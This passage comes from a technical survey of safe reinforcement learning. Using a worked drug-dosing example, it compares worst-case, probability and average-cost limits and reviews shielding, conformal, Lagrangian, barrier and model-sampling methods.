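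The gate calculation matches the grid world where the agent would not go east when return had to be certain. Only one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would have blocked the way back, so the move was safe with probability 80%. But the agent moved east only when the required chance of return was 60% or lower, because the method counted the 20% risk as 40%. With a 25% limit on the probability of failure, the agent would have refused the move even though the actual risk was only 20%.

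The second experiment simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using real height measurements. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy) fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
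|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover could not explore at all when its return had to be certain, which supports the case against a zero-risk rule. With no return requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious rover in the table. A rover that had to meet the 98% requirement only in the average model did just as badly, as the gate example suggests. Lowering the requirement from 98% to 70% let the rover learn almost five times as much but raised the permitted risk from 2% to 30%, which may be acceptable for a cheap rover but hardly for a patient.

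### Shields with a risk allowance

A *shield* is a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions that break the safety rule. Many shields assess each state without counting the risk that the agent has already run. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses a shield of this kind, which permits an action if the best continuation keeps the risk over the next few steps below a threshold. With a threshold of 10%, it would permit the high dose every time the patient is ill, so one patient in six could again lose their kidneys.

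*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) solves this problem by making the remaining risk allowance part of the state. The shield requires the *safety dynamics*, the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety, but not the rewards. In the paper's Pac-Man test, for example, it needs a model of how the ghost moves but no information about the coins.

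The shield starts from β(s), the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s. This is 1 for a failed state, and otherwise

β(s) = min over a of Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

In the treatment example, β is 0 for an ill or recovered patient, 0.2 for a strained patient and 1 after kidney failure. The usual way to solve this equation approaches β from below, and an underestimate would make the shield unsafe. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use algorithms that also approach it from above.

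The agent begins with an allowance q equal to the limit δ. Whenever it picks an action, it also assigns an allowance to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the average of these allowances, weighted by the transition probabilities, is at most q and no next state gets less than its β.

Suppose an ill patient starts with an allowance of 0.1. The high dose leads to strain half the time, and a strained patient needs an allowance of at least 0.2. The dose therefore requires an allowance of 0.1, and the shield permits it. If strain follows, the agent has an allowance of 0.2 and must withhold the drug, which uses up the whole allowance. The patient then returns to the ill state with an allowance of 0, and the agent can give only low doses or no drug. With a starting allowance of 0.14, the patient would return with 0.1 left, enough for a second high dose. The shield also permits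 random mixtures of actions, so with an allowance of 0.05 the agent can give the high dose with probability one half.

Because a failed state must receive an allowance of 1 and the average allowance never rises, the probability of failure cannot exceed the starting allowance. This limit holds for any policy that acts through the shield, including an untrained one, so it applies in every training episode as well as in deployment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, when β is exact, the best policy under the shield is the best of all safe policies. If β is slightly too high, little reward is lost, as long as some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires.

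Training that keeps to the limit can still include failures. With a limit of 10%, 1,000 training episodes can include about 100 kidney failures.

They tested the shield in six simulated environments, with limits between 0.1% and 5% and up to about 100,000 states. The shield kept the agent within the limit throughout, and in four of the environments the agent also reached or nearly reached the maximum reward. The shielded agent learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially in two tasks where the direct route led through lava. Two standard methods for constrained learning, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, earned less reward in every environment. But the comparison favours the shield, because it was given the safety dynamics from the start, while the other two methods had to learn about danger by trial and error.

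*ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to agents without a model. It replaces β with a learned estimate of risk, so the guarantee depends on that estimate's accuracy. The theoretical results focus on deterministic environments.

### Probabilities from recorded runs

In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) derive a probability of safety from data without assuming a particular form for the dynamics. They train a neural network to predict the next state, first on data from random actions and later on data from the current policy. To check a policy, they run it from many starting states and record how much the real states differ from the predicted ones.

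*Conformal prediction* turns these errors into a safety margin. With 99 recorded runs, the margin for 90% coverage is the 90th smallest error. A new run's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the recorded errors, so it falls within the margin with at least 90% probability. This guarantee only requires new runs to come from the same source as the recorded ones.

*Reachability analysis* then draws the margin around the predicted path at every step up to a horizon K, and checks whether the resulting tube touches any unsafe state. If V out of N starting states pass this check, the probability of staying safe for K steps is at least

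(V/N − √(ln(2/ε) / 2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − ε),

where α is the share of runs that may leave the tube and ε allows for an unlucky sample of starting states. The square root comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to lie from the true one. Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. With these values, even a policy that passes from every starting state gets a guarantee of only about 83%. A stronger guarantee needs a smaller α, which widens the tube and makes the check harder to pass.

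They compared their method with five others in seven simulated tasks. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while none of the others gave a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two of the other methods did about as well on the drone tasks, but mainly because their drones had learned to stay in place.

The formula is valid only if coverage holds for every starting state. Conformal prediction alone guarantees coverage only on average, so it might be close to 100% for mild cases and much lower for severe ones. The method also assumes that the agent observes the full state. Because it checks a policy only after training and does not limit the random actions that supply the first data, it is a way to approve a policy before deployment, not a method of safe exploration.

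*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) aims to cover the learning phase too. Its agent learns a model that estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, and a precomputed backup policy takes over when necessary. This approach gives a provable lower bound on the probability of safety.

### If the model is wrong

A critic can object that a stated probability is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Suppose the doctor believes that strained kidneys fail in 20% of cases when the true figure is 40%. The shield still permits one high dose under a 10% limit, but 20% of patients lose their kidneys. The worst-case rule does not have this weakness.

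Defenders of probability limits accept that a single estimate of the model is not enough to enforce them. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that shields built on point estimates can break the limit. Their shield uses data to build a set of models that contains the true model with high confidence, and applies the limit to the worst model in the set. They prove that the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under every model in the set. With more data, the set shrinks and the shield permits more policies.

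This protection can require a lot of data. Suppose 20 out of 100 strained patients lost their kidneys without the drug. By Hoeffding's inequality, the doctor can be 95% confident that the true rate lies between 6% and 34%. At 34%, one high dose carries a risk of 17%, so the robust shield forbids it under a limit of 10%. Even a limit of 12% would allow the dose only if the upper end fell to 24%, which takes about 1,150 strained patients if the observed rate stays at 20%. About 230 of them would lose their kidneys. Hospital records might already contain that many cases, but an agent that had to collect them itself would do far more harm than the limit is meant to allow.

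Caution can also prevent the agent from collecting the data it needs. Brorholt and colleagues give the example of an action whose risk lies somewhere between 10% and 30%, when the limit is 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, and if the agent can learn about it only by trying it, the range never narrows. An optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits the action, which lets the agent learn but may break the limit in the meantime. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows which transitions are possible and has to learn only their probabilities, so their method does not solve the problem of outcomes that no trial has shown.

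Defenders can add that a wrong probability shows up in the results, as with the hospital that promised a risk of at most 10%. But the error takes longer to detect when failures are rare. If the true rate were twice the promised limit, a limit of one in a thousand would require about 10,000 patients to show the error as clearly as 100 patients would with a limit of 10%.

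## The case for limiting average harm

Many harms vary in amount, unlike kidney failure, which either happens or doesn't. A patient may have two days of nausea or ten, and a robot's joints wear a little with every movement. Limiting the probability of failure in such cases requires a cut-off, such as the number of days of nausea that counts as a failure, and every smaller number is then treated as equally harmless. An expected-cost constraint needs no cut-off. It adds up harm day by day, just as the agent adds up reward, so most methods for maximising total reward also help to limit total cost.

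### Counting doses instead of comparing policies

If the doctor knows the transition probabilities, a linear program finds the best policy. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies x(s, a), the expected number of times per course that the agent takes action a in state s. The program maximises

Σ r(s, a) x(s, a)

subject to

Σ c(s, a) x(s, a) ≤ d,

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′ in which treatment continues,

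and x(s, a) ≥ 0. Here r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the expected reward and cost of one step, and μ(s′) is the probability that a course starts in s′. The balance equations require the expected number of visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) notes that such equations are also sufficient, so any frequencies that satisfy them belong to some policy. For processes that never end, a discount factor keeps the sums finite.

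In the treatment example, let h and l be the expected numbers of high and low doses on ill days, and w the expected number of strained days without the drug. The other frequencies are zero in the best solution. The program becomes:

- maximise 4h + l − w
- ill days: h + l = 1 + 0.8l + 0.8w
- strained days: w = 0.5h
- kidney failures: 0.2w ≤ 0.1

The solution is h = 1, l = 2 and w = 0.5, with a reward of 5.5. Dividing each frequency by the total for its state turns the frequencies back into a policy, as *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains. On an ill day, the doctor should therefore give the high dose with probability h/(h + l), or one third. This is the memoryless policy from the opening section.

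A computer can easily solve a problem with 50 states and 4 actions, which has 200 unknowns, 50 balance equations and one limit on average harm. Limiting a second kind of harm, such as nausea, adds one more constraint. With a single limit, there is always a best policy that randomises in at most one state, so a hospital would have few random decisions to defend.

### A price on harm

The solution also shows how much the best reward rises when the limit on harm is loosened. If the hospital raises its limit from 10% to 11%, the best reward rises from 5.5 to 5.55, a rate of 5 points for each additional kidney failure. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and it equals the penalty at which the agent switched between high and low doses. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies λ with the shadow price in resource allocation, the amount by which the best result would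 improve with one more unit of a scarce resource.

The hospital can use this Lagrange multiplier to check whether its limit makes sense. Five points are worth five days of illness. A doctor who thinks a kidney is worth more than that has a reason to lower the limit. In this model, that reason holds all the way to zero, because the multiplier is the same at every limit below 16.7%. Above 16.7%, the multiplier is zero because even the high-dose policy stays within the limit.

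When the model is unknown, the same multiplier lets the agent use standard learning methods. The *Lagrangian* combines reward and cost in one quantity,

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d),

where V_r and V_c are the expected total reward and cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. If some policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit, the right λ gives the same best value as the constrained problem. As the opening section showed, a fixed λ may still leave several policies tied, so the agent usually has to mix policies to meet the limit.

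*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows that learning with the constraint can take about as many episodes as learning without it. Its algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and solves a series of unconstrained MDPs. It needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and ε is both the acceptable loss of reward and the acceptable excess over the cost limit.

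If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to the order of SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. With a 10% limit on kidney failure, ζ is 0.1, because low doses never cause it. For a ten-day course, the bound grows by a factor of H²/ζ², or 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Both results concern the policy that the algorithm returns at the end. During learning, the algorithm is designed to underestimate the harm of actions it has seldom tried, which encourages exploration but makes an untested dose look safer than the data justify.

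### Why the price overshoots

*Primal-dual* methods alternate between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ. Suppose λ starts at 0. After each round of patients, the agent raises λ by three times the excess over the 10% limit, or lowers it by three times the slack.

At first the agent gives the high dose on every ill day, and 16.7% of patients lose their kidneys. λ rises by 0.2 each round, so it takes 25 rounds to reach 5. The agent then switches to low doses, which cause no failures, and λ falls by 0.3 in the next round, which brings back the high dose. In the long run, the agent gives the high dose in three rounds out of five, and the average failure rate is exactly 10%. But the rate in any one round is either 16.7% or zero. Smaller adjustments would only lengthen the first run of unsafe rounds.

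In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) count only the excesses over the limit, so a very cautious episode can no longer cancel a dangerous one. They also add two terms to the Lagrangian, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that discourages large swings in λ. The policy then responds gradually to λ instead of jumping between extremes.

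They prove that the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average excess per episode tends to zero. In their simulations, the unmodified methods did not achieve this. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the bound on the total excess to order √T over T episodes. Ignoring constants, this bound allows an average excess of 0.1 over the first 100 episodes and 0.01 over the first 10,000.

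### Staying inside the limit

A *log barrier* raises the price before the agent reaches the limit. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use a log-barrier method called LB-SGD, which for a single constraint maximises

V_r(π) + η log(d − V_c(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches the limit. Its slope acts as a price on harm equal to η divided by the remaining margin, d − V_c.

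With a 10% limit on kidney failure and η = 0.05, the penalty per unit of added risk is 1 at a failure risk of 5%, 5 at 9% and 50 at 9.9%. The high dose is worth its risk only while this penalty is at most 5, so the agent settles at a risk of 9% and earns 5.45, slightly less than the maximum of 5.5. With η = 0.01, it settles at 9.8% and earns 5.49.

The agent does not know its true margin, so it estimates the margin and the direction of improvement from recorded runs. Close to the limit, a small error in the margin causes a large error in the barrier's penalty weight, and halving the margin requires about 16 times as many runs for the same accuracy. The agent must also keep its steps short, since a long one could carry it past the barrier. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which applies a similar barrier to learning from human judgements,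 explains that short steps are safe because no update uses up more than half of the margin the agent can be confident it has.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries keeps average harm within the limit. The proof assumes that the agent starts from a policy known to be safe and that, near the limit, some small change to the policy always lowers average harm at a minimum rate. Without the second assumption, the agent could come so close to the limit that estimating its margin would take an enormous number of runs. The proof also assumes that the policies are random enough to keep exploring and flexible enough to come close to the best one.

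To come within about ε of the best reward, LB-SGD needs on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples. The best comparable method needs ε⁻⁴, but guarantees only that the average violation over the whole run is zero. Safety in every round thus takes ε⁻² times as many samples, which is 100 times as many for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 times as many for ε = 0.01. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration must take this many samples or whether a better method or proof could reduce the number.

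The full bound is far too large for planning a trial. For one constraint, it contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻²², which is 10²² when the discount factor γ is 0.9. In a small grid world, however, LB-SGD stayed within the limit without manual tuning of its step size, while two other methods needed tuning to do the same. It also learned from fewer samples than one of them, a primal-dual method.

### Exploring from a cautious policy

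LB-SGD improves its policy step by step but does not seek out informative experiences, a limitation Wendl and colleagues criticise in such methods. Their algorithm, SOOPER, adds a bonus for visiting states and actions whose outcomes are uncertain, and uses its cautious prior policy to control the risk.

Suppose the limit is an average of ten days of nausea per course, and a patient has already had four. The agent estimates that trying a new dose once and then following the cautious policy would cause three more days. It then adds a penalty for its uncertainty about the model. If the penalty is two days, the total is nine, so the agent tries the dose. If the penalty is four days, the total is eleven, so the agent follows the cautious policy instead. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the agent has to fall back on the cautious policy less often.

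SOOPER trains its policy in a learned simulation, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from that point, so it learns to avoid handing over control wherever it can safely do better. This turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one without using a Lagrange multiplier.

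Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the limit in every episode. They also prove that the total shortfall in reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. Besides the known bounds on the dynamics, the proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe under every model the agent considers possible at the start. From each state, this policy must also have an expected future cost no higher than that of the best constrained policy. In the treatment example, giving low doses and withholding the drug after strain meets both conditions, but such a policy may not be available for a new drug.

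Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with prior policies trained on slightly wrong dynamics. It stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five. On a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around tyres, it ended with about twice the reward of its prior policy, again without exceeding the limit.

### Testing each policy on many possible models

A penalty for uncertainty can make an agent more cautious than necessary. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of possible models and accept a policy only if its expected cost is low enough in every one. They set a limit slightly stricter than d because even the best sampled model will differ a little from the real system. After each episode, the agent adjusts the samples to fit the data.

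The guarantee requires at least one sample to be close to the truth. If each sample has a 10% chance of being close, 29 samples are enough for 95% confidence, just as 29 clean trials were enough to exclude a 10% failure rate. But the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. If the chance is 10% for each quantity, a state with six quantities needs about three million samples. The samples are simulated models rather than patients, but the agent has to test its policies on all of them. Accepting a looser match reduces the number of samples but requires a stricter cost limit. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer samples work in practice, although the proof does not cover such small numbers.

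Their agent also explores differently from SOOPER. It maximises reward but must choose a policy that will encounter enough uncertainty to be informative. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it, and learning stops when no safe policy can.

Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all episodes stay within the average limit and the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe changes. The agent may miss a better policy that it could reach only by passing through unsafe ones. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth and of limited complexity, and that at least one initial policy is safe, with some margin, under all the models allowed at the start.

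In two simulated balancing tasks, the method stayed within the limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model violated it in both tasks. The method also stayed within the limit on a real car and improved on a policy learned from recorded drives. But the car experiment had only three runs, and three runs without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, only violation rates above 63%. The evidence for a high-probability guarantee therefore still comes mainly from the proof.

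### Five units of damage on average

All these methods limit an average, which can stay within the limit even when some episodes are very bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-action example. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was. Going right ends the episode.

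If the agent goes left with probability p each time, the expected number of left moves is p/(1 − p). For an average damage limit of c, the best memoryless policy therefore has p = c/(1 + c). With c = 5, p is 5/6. Damage exceeds five units if the agent goes left at least six times in a row, which has probability (5/6)⁶, or 33%. About 13% of episodes exceed ten units and 2% exceed twenty. One in six ends immediately, with no damage and no reward.

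Another policy goes left exactly five times and then right. It also earns 5 on average, but it never causes more than five units of damage. It must track the remaining damage budget, which a memoryless policy cannot do. Both policies satisfy the expected-cost constraint and earn the same expected reward, so the constraint does not favor the predictable one, which is a serious defect if the sixth unit of damage kills a patient.

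In a second version of the example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. For c = 5, both kinds of policy now earn about 8.3 on average. The policy with a budget earns at least 5 in every episode, while the memoryless one earns nothing in about one episode in nine. So in this case, controlling the worst damage does not lower the average reward and makes the reward more reliable.

Defenders of the average can reply that the sixth unit of harm is often no worse than the first. Suppose each left move uses one vial of a drug, and a hospital treats 10,000 patients with the memoryless policy. It will need about 50,000 vials, with a roughly 95% chance that the total is within 1,100 of that number. The hospital pays for the total, so it doesn't matter if one patient uses twenty vials and another uses none. The same holds for a motor that wears out after a certain amount of use, however that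 use is divided between episodes. In these cases, a limit of five units in every episode would protect against nothing, and could forbid an occasional long episode whose benefits clearly outweigh its harm.

Mild side effects are a harder case. The average is the right quantity to limit if ten patients with one day of nausea each are together as badly off as one patient with ten days. That may be a fair assumption for a day or two of nausea, but it becomes less plausible as the number of days grows, because the patient who is sick for ten days doesn't benefit from the others having none.

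## When the criteria select the same policies

If the hospital's limit on nausea is zero days, it doesn't matter whether the limit applies to the average patient or to each one, because the average can be zero only if no patient has nausea. Rules that permit the same policies also have the same best policy, whatever the reward. The three safety rules permit the same policies only under special conditions. In other cases, a designer can often enforce one rule by imposing another, but this usually lowers the reward.

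### A limit of zero

Let C be the total cost of a course, the sum of the costs cₜ at each step, and suppose that no cost is ever negative. Then these statements are equivalent:

- E[C] = 0.
- C = 0 with probability one.
- At every step t, cₜ = 0 with probability one.

To see why, suppose C exceeded some positive amount x with positive probability p. Its average would then be at least xp, which is positive. So if the average is zero, C is zero with probability one. A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so no step can carry any risk. Conversely, if every step has zero risk, the risks add up to zero, so the average cost is zero.

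Castellano and colleagues note this equivalence for their damage signal. The first form would allow standard methods for average costs, but they choose the step-by-step form, which leads to the barrier function.

In a finite model, a policy that breaks the zero limit must have some chain of possible transitions that ends in failure. Any such chain has finitely many steps, each with positive probability, so the chain itself has positive probability. Whether a policy is safe therefore depends only on the support of the transition probabilities, as with backward pruning.

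The equivalence does not hold if costs can be negative or if the limit is above zero. A drug that damages the kidneys of half the patients and improves those of the other half by the same amount has an average cost of zero. With a limit of 0.1% on kidney failure, the doctor in the treatment example may give the first-day high dose to one patient in a hundred, chosen at random.

"With probability one" and "in the worst case" can also differ when a harm does not occur at any particular time. A patient on low doses has an 80% chance each day of still being ill the next, so the patient could stay ill forever. The probability of this is zero, so an almost-sure rule that every patient must recover permits low doses, while a worst-case rule forbids them. The two rules can also differ in models with continuous states. A robot that stops at a random position has zero probability of stopping exactly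 on a given point, so if that point is hazardous, an almost-sure rule still permits the robot's policy, while a worst-case rule forbids it.

Even when the criteria permit the same policies, learning is not equally easy under each criterion. Many methods for average costs need a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit, but no such policy exists when the limit is zero, because average cost cannot be negative. For example, Liu, Li and Yang's bound for a final policy within the limit becomes infinite at a limit of zero, because there is no gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost.

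### Failures that can happen only once

When the first failure ends the course, the number of failures is either 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of failure. An expected-cost constraint and a whole-course chance constraint with the same limit therefore permit the same policies, whatever the limit. The worst-case rule remains stricter unless the limit is zero.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) uses this equality to turn a chance constraint into a constrained MDP. It counts each failure only once by sending the failed agent to a state with a cost of 1 and then to a zero-cost state, where it stays forever. If every day in the failed state had a cost of 1 instead, a kidney failure on the third day of a ten-day course would count as eight failures.

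The equality also fails under discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a death at step 100 counts for only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A policy under which every patient died at step 230 would have an expected discounted cost of about 0.099 and would satisfy a limit of 10%.

Wagener and colleagues interpret the discounted cost as a weighted average of failure probabilities over courses of different lengths, with the most weight on short ones. This is equivalent to giving each course a 1% chance of stopping at every step and counting only failures before it stops. That may suit a machine that could be retired at any time, but it hardly suits a patient, who can still be harmed after step 100. Where courses have a fixed length, the designer can discount the reward and leave the safety cost undiscounted.

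### Three visits to the clinic

Suppose a patient visits a clinic three times, and the doctor can choose an aggressive treatment at each visit. Each use has an independent 2% risk of serious failure, and the hospital sets a limit of 0.059. If the doctor uses the treatment at all three visits, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98³, or 0.0588. The expected number of failures depends on whether the patient can have more than one.

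| | Failures can recur | The first failure ends the course |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any failure | 0.0588 | 0.0588 |
| Expected number of failures | 0.0600 | 0.0588 |

If failures can recur, three uses satisfy the chance constraint but exceed the limit on the expected number of failures. If the first failure ends the course, the second use happens only with probability 0.98 and the third with probability 0.98². The expected number of failures is then 0.02 + 0.0196 + 0.0192, or 0.0588, so three uses satisfy both constraints.

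When failures can recur, the doctor can get the same result by giving up the aggressive treatment after the first failure. This plan has an expected 0.0588 failures and satisfies both rules, while the plan that continues the treatment regardless satisfies only the chance constraint. So in this case the stricter rule forbids only continuing a treatment that has already harmed the patient, which few doctors would want to do.

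The difference is tiny here because two failures in one patient are rare. Over 50 visits, the expected number of failures would be 1 and the probability of any failure would be 64%. Dependence between visits can widen the gap even in a short course. Suppose 2% of patients are allergic to the treatment and react every time, while nobody else reacts. Each visit still has a 2% risk, and the expected number of failures over three visits is still 0.06, but only 2% of patients have any failure.

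### Nothing left to chance

If the dynamics and the policy are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, only one trajectory is possible. Its total cost C is a fixed number, so the average cost is also C, and the probability that C exceeds d is either 0 or 1. Limiting the average cost to d is therefore equivalent to requiring C ≤ d with probability one, or with probability at least 1 − δ for any δ below 1.

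If randomised policies are allowed, the criteria can select different policies even in a deterministic environment. Suppose the damage limit is 5 units, and a robot can take either a route with a reward of 10 and 10 units of damage or one with a reward of 2 and no damage.

- An almost-sure constraint permits only the second route, for a reward of 2.
- A chance constraint with δ = 10% lets the robot take the first route one time in ten, for an average reward of 2.8.
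- An expected-cost constraint lets it choose by a fair coin flip, for an average reward of 6.

If the robot had to commit to one route, all three rules would select the second.

Varying starting states have a similar effect. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum under a limit on average cost. The agents met the limit by favouring safety from some starting positions and performance from others, so the cost of an individual run could be far above it. In a hospital, this would mean offsetting greater risks to some groups of patients with extra protection for others.

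A learning agent rarely meets these conditions, because many learning methods explore by choosing actions at random. The criteria may therefore select the same final policy but allow different actions during training.

### Limits below the smallest possible risk

A finite model has finitely many memoryless deterministic policies. Let p be the smallest nonzero failure probability among them. If δ is below p, any such policy that satisfies the chance constraint has zero probability of failure. The expected number of failures is never smaller than the probability of failure, so a limit below p on the expected number has the same effect. All three rules then permit the same memoryless deterministic policies.

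In the treatment example, an ill patient risks kidney failure only if the policy gives high doses. The risk is one in six if the doctor withholds the drug after strain and one in three otherwise, so p, the lower of these risks, is 16.7%. Any limit below p, including 10%, allows only policies that never cause kidney failure.

But this holds only for deterministic, memoryless policies. The plan with a single high dose on the first day uses memory, and its risk is 10%. If the doctor gives low doses for ten days and a high dose on the eleventh only if the patient is still ill, the risk falls to about 1.1%. Delaying the high dose further can bring the risk below any positive limit, so there is no smallest positive risk when policies can use memory and treatment has no maximum length.

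When the number of clinic visits is fixed, any deterministic plan that ever uses the aggressive treatment has a risk of at least 2%, even if the plan depends on what happened earlier. If the risk limit is 1.9%, the doctor must either avoid the treatment or randomise, for example by giving it once to 95% of patients.

The designer has to know p to apply this condition. A general lower bound exists but is too small to help. If a deterministic policy without memory can fail, some path to failure visits no state twice. With |S| states and a fixed starting state, that path has at most |S| − 1 transitions, each with probability at least ρ. The risk is therefore at least ρ to the power |S| − 1, which is 10⁻⁴⁹ for 50 states and ρ = 0.1. No trial could check a limit that low. In some drug-dosing problems, an ordering of patient states offers a more practical route to agreement between the criteria.

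### When one rule implies another

Outside these conditions, some rules still imply others. A policy that can never fail satisfies every limit on the probability or expected number of failures, and a policy whose total cost never exceeds d also has an average of at most d. For failures that can recur over T + 1 steps,

Pr(any failure) ≤ E[number of failures] ≤ (T + 1) · Pr(any failure).

The first inequality is the *union bound*. It holds because a course with at least one failure adds 1 to the count of failed courses and at least 1 to the count of failures. The second holds because no course can have more than T + 1 failures. The second inequality is an equality for the allergic patients, since 0.06 is three times 0.02. The first is an equality when the first failure ends the course.

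A designer can therefore limit the probability of failure to δ by limiting the expected number of failures to δ. Limiting the probability to δ, however, guarantees only that the expected number is at most (T + 1)δ.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* uses these inequalities to bound the reward lost under the stricter rule. Let λ be the shadow price, the extra reward for each additional expected failure allowed at the limit δ. Raising the limit on the expected number of failures from δ to (T + 1)δ gains at most λTδ, because this rate never rises as the limit loosens. The best reward under the probability limit lies between the best rewards under those two limits, so the reward lost under the stricter rule is also at most λTδ. The proof assumes that the agent can represent every policy.

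Suppose each use of the aggressive treatment is worth one point. The doctor can use it 3 times on average under the probability limit and 2.95 times under the limit of 0.059 on the expected number, so the actual loss is 0.05 points. Here λ is 50 points per expected failure, so the bound on this loss is 50 × 2 × 0.059, or 5.9 points, almost twice the value of all three treatments. The bound is zero at δ = 0, where the two rules agree anyway, but it may not be small for small positive limits, because λ can rise as δ falls. In the paper's simulations, the bound shrank with stricter limits in one navigation task but showed no clear trend in a harder one.

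The same paper compared the two rules on a simulated moon lander that had to stay below a speed limit throughout the landing, with a target of 95% safe landings. Two agents trained on the probability of safety reached 93.3% and 95.3%, while an agent trained on a cumulative constraint reached 89.0%. By the union bound, an agent that kept the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.05 would have landed safely at least 95% of the time, so the cumulative agent must have missed that limit or trained with a looser one. The experiment therefore compares learning methods more than rules.

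In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) look for a compromise between limiting the probability of failure and limiting the expected number of unsafe steps. The probability is hard to learn from because its gradient estimates depend on whole episodes and are very noisy. Counting unsafe steps gives steadier estimates but enforces a stricter rule than necessary. Chen and Paternain count overlapping windows of N + 1 consecutive steps and require the expected number of windows containing a failure to be at most δ. When N = 0, this is the limit on the expected number of failures. When N = T, the only window is the whole episode, so the rule becomes the chance constraint. For every N, the union bound over windows guarantees a failure probability of at most δ.

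The rules in between can, however, be stricter than either extreme. With N = 1, the three visits form two windows, one covering the first and second visits and the other the second and third. Each window contains a failure with probability 3.96%, so the expected number of unsafe windows is 0.079, compared with 0.06 for N = 0 and 0.0588 for N = 2. A failure at the second visit counts twice because it lies in both windows. Chen and Paternain's algorithm largely avoids this problem because it adjusts the penalty for unsafe behaviour according to how often whole episodes are safe, and uses the windows only to shape the reward. In tests on six simulated tasks, they report a better balance of reward and safety than under either extreme.

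Discounting weakens the union bound as well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a cumulative constraint that gives each of the T + 1 steps an equal share of δ and discounts these shares like the failures. The failure probability can then exceed δ by an error that disappears as the discount factor approaches 1. For 101 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 and δ = 10%, it can reach 17% if all the risk lies in the last step. Limiting the discounted number of failures to δγᵀ, or 3.7%, restores the full guarantee. But a failure at the first step is not discounted, so this limit restricts early risks almost three times as tightly as necessary.

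For harms that vary in amount, Markov's inequality gives a similar one-way result:

Pr(C ≥ x) ≤ E[C] / x.

If patients average at most 0.6 days of nausea, at most 10% can have six days or more. The converse is false because limiting that share to 10% does not limit how long those patients are sick.

### Adding memory to the state

Some criteria select the same policies only after the designer changes the problem. When failures can recur, for example, the designer can add a variable that records whether the patient has already had one, and assign a cost of 1 only to the first. The expected cost is then the probability of at least one failure. In the clinic, this probability is 0.0588 for three uses, whether or not treatment continues after a failure.

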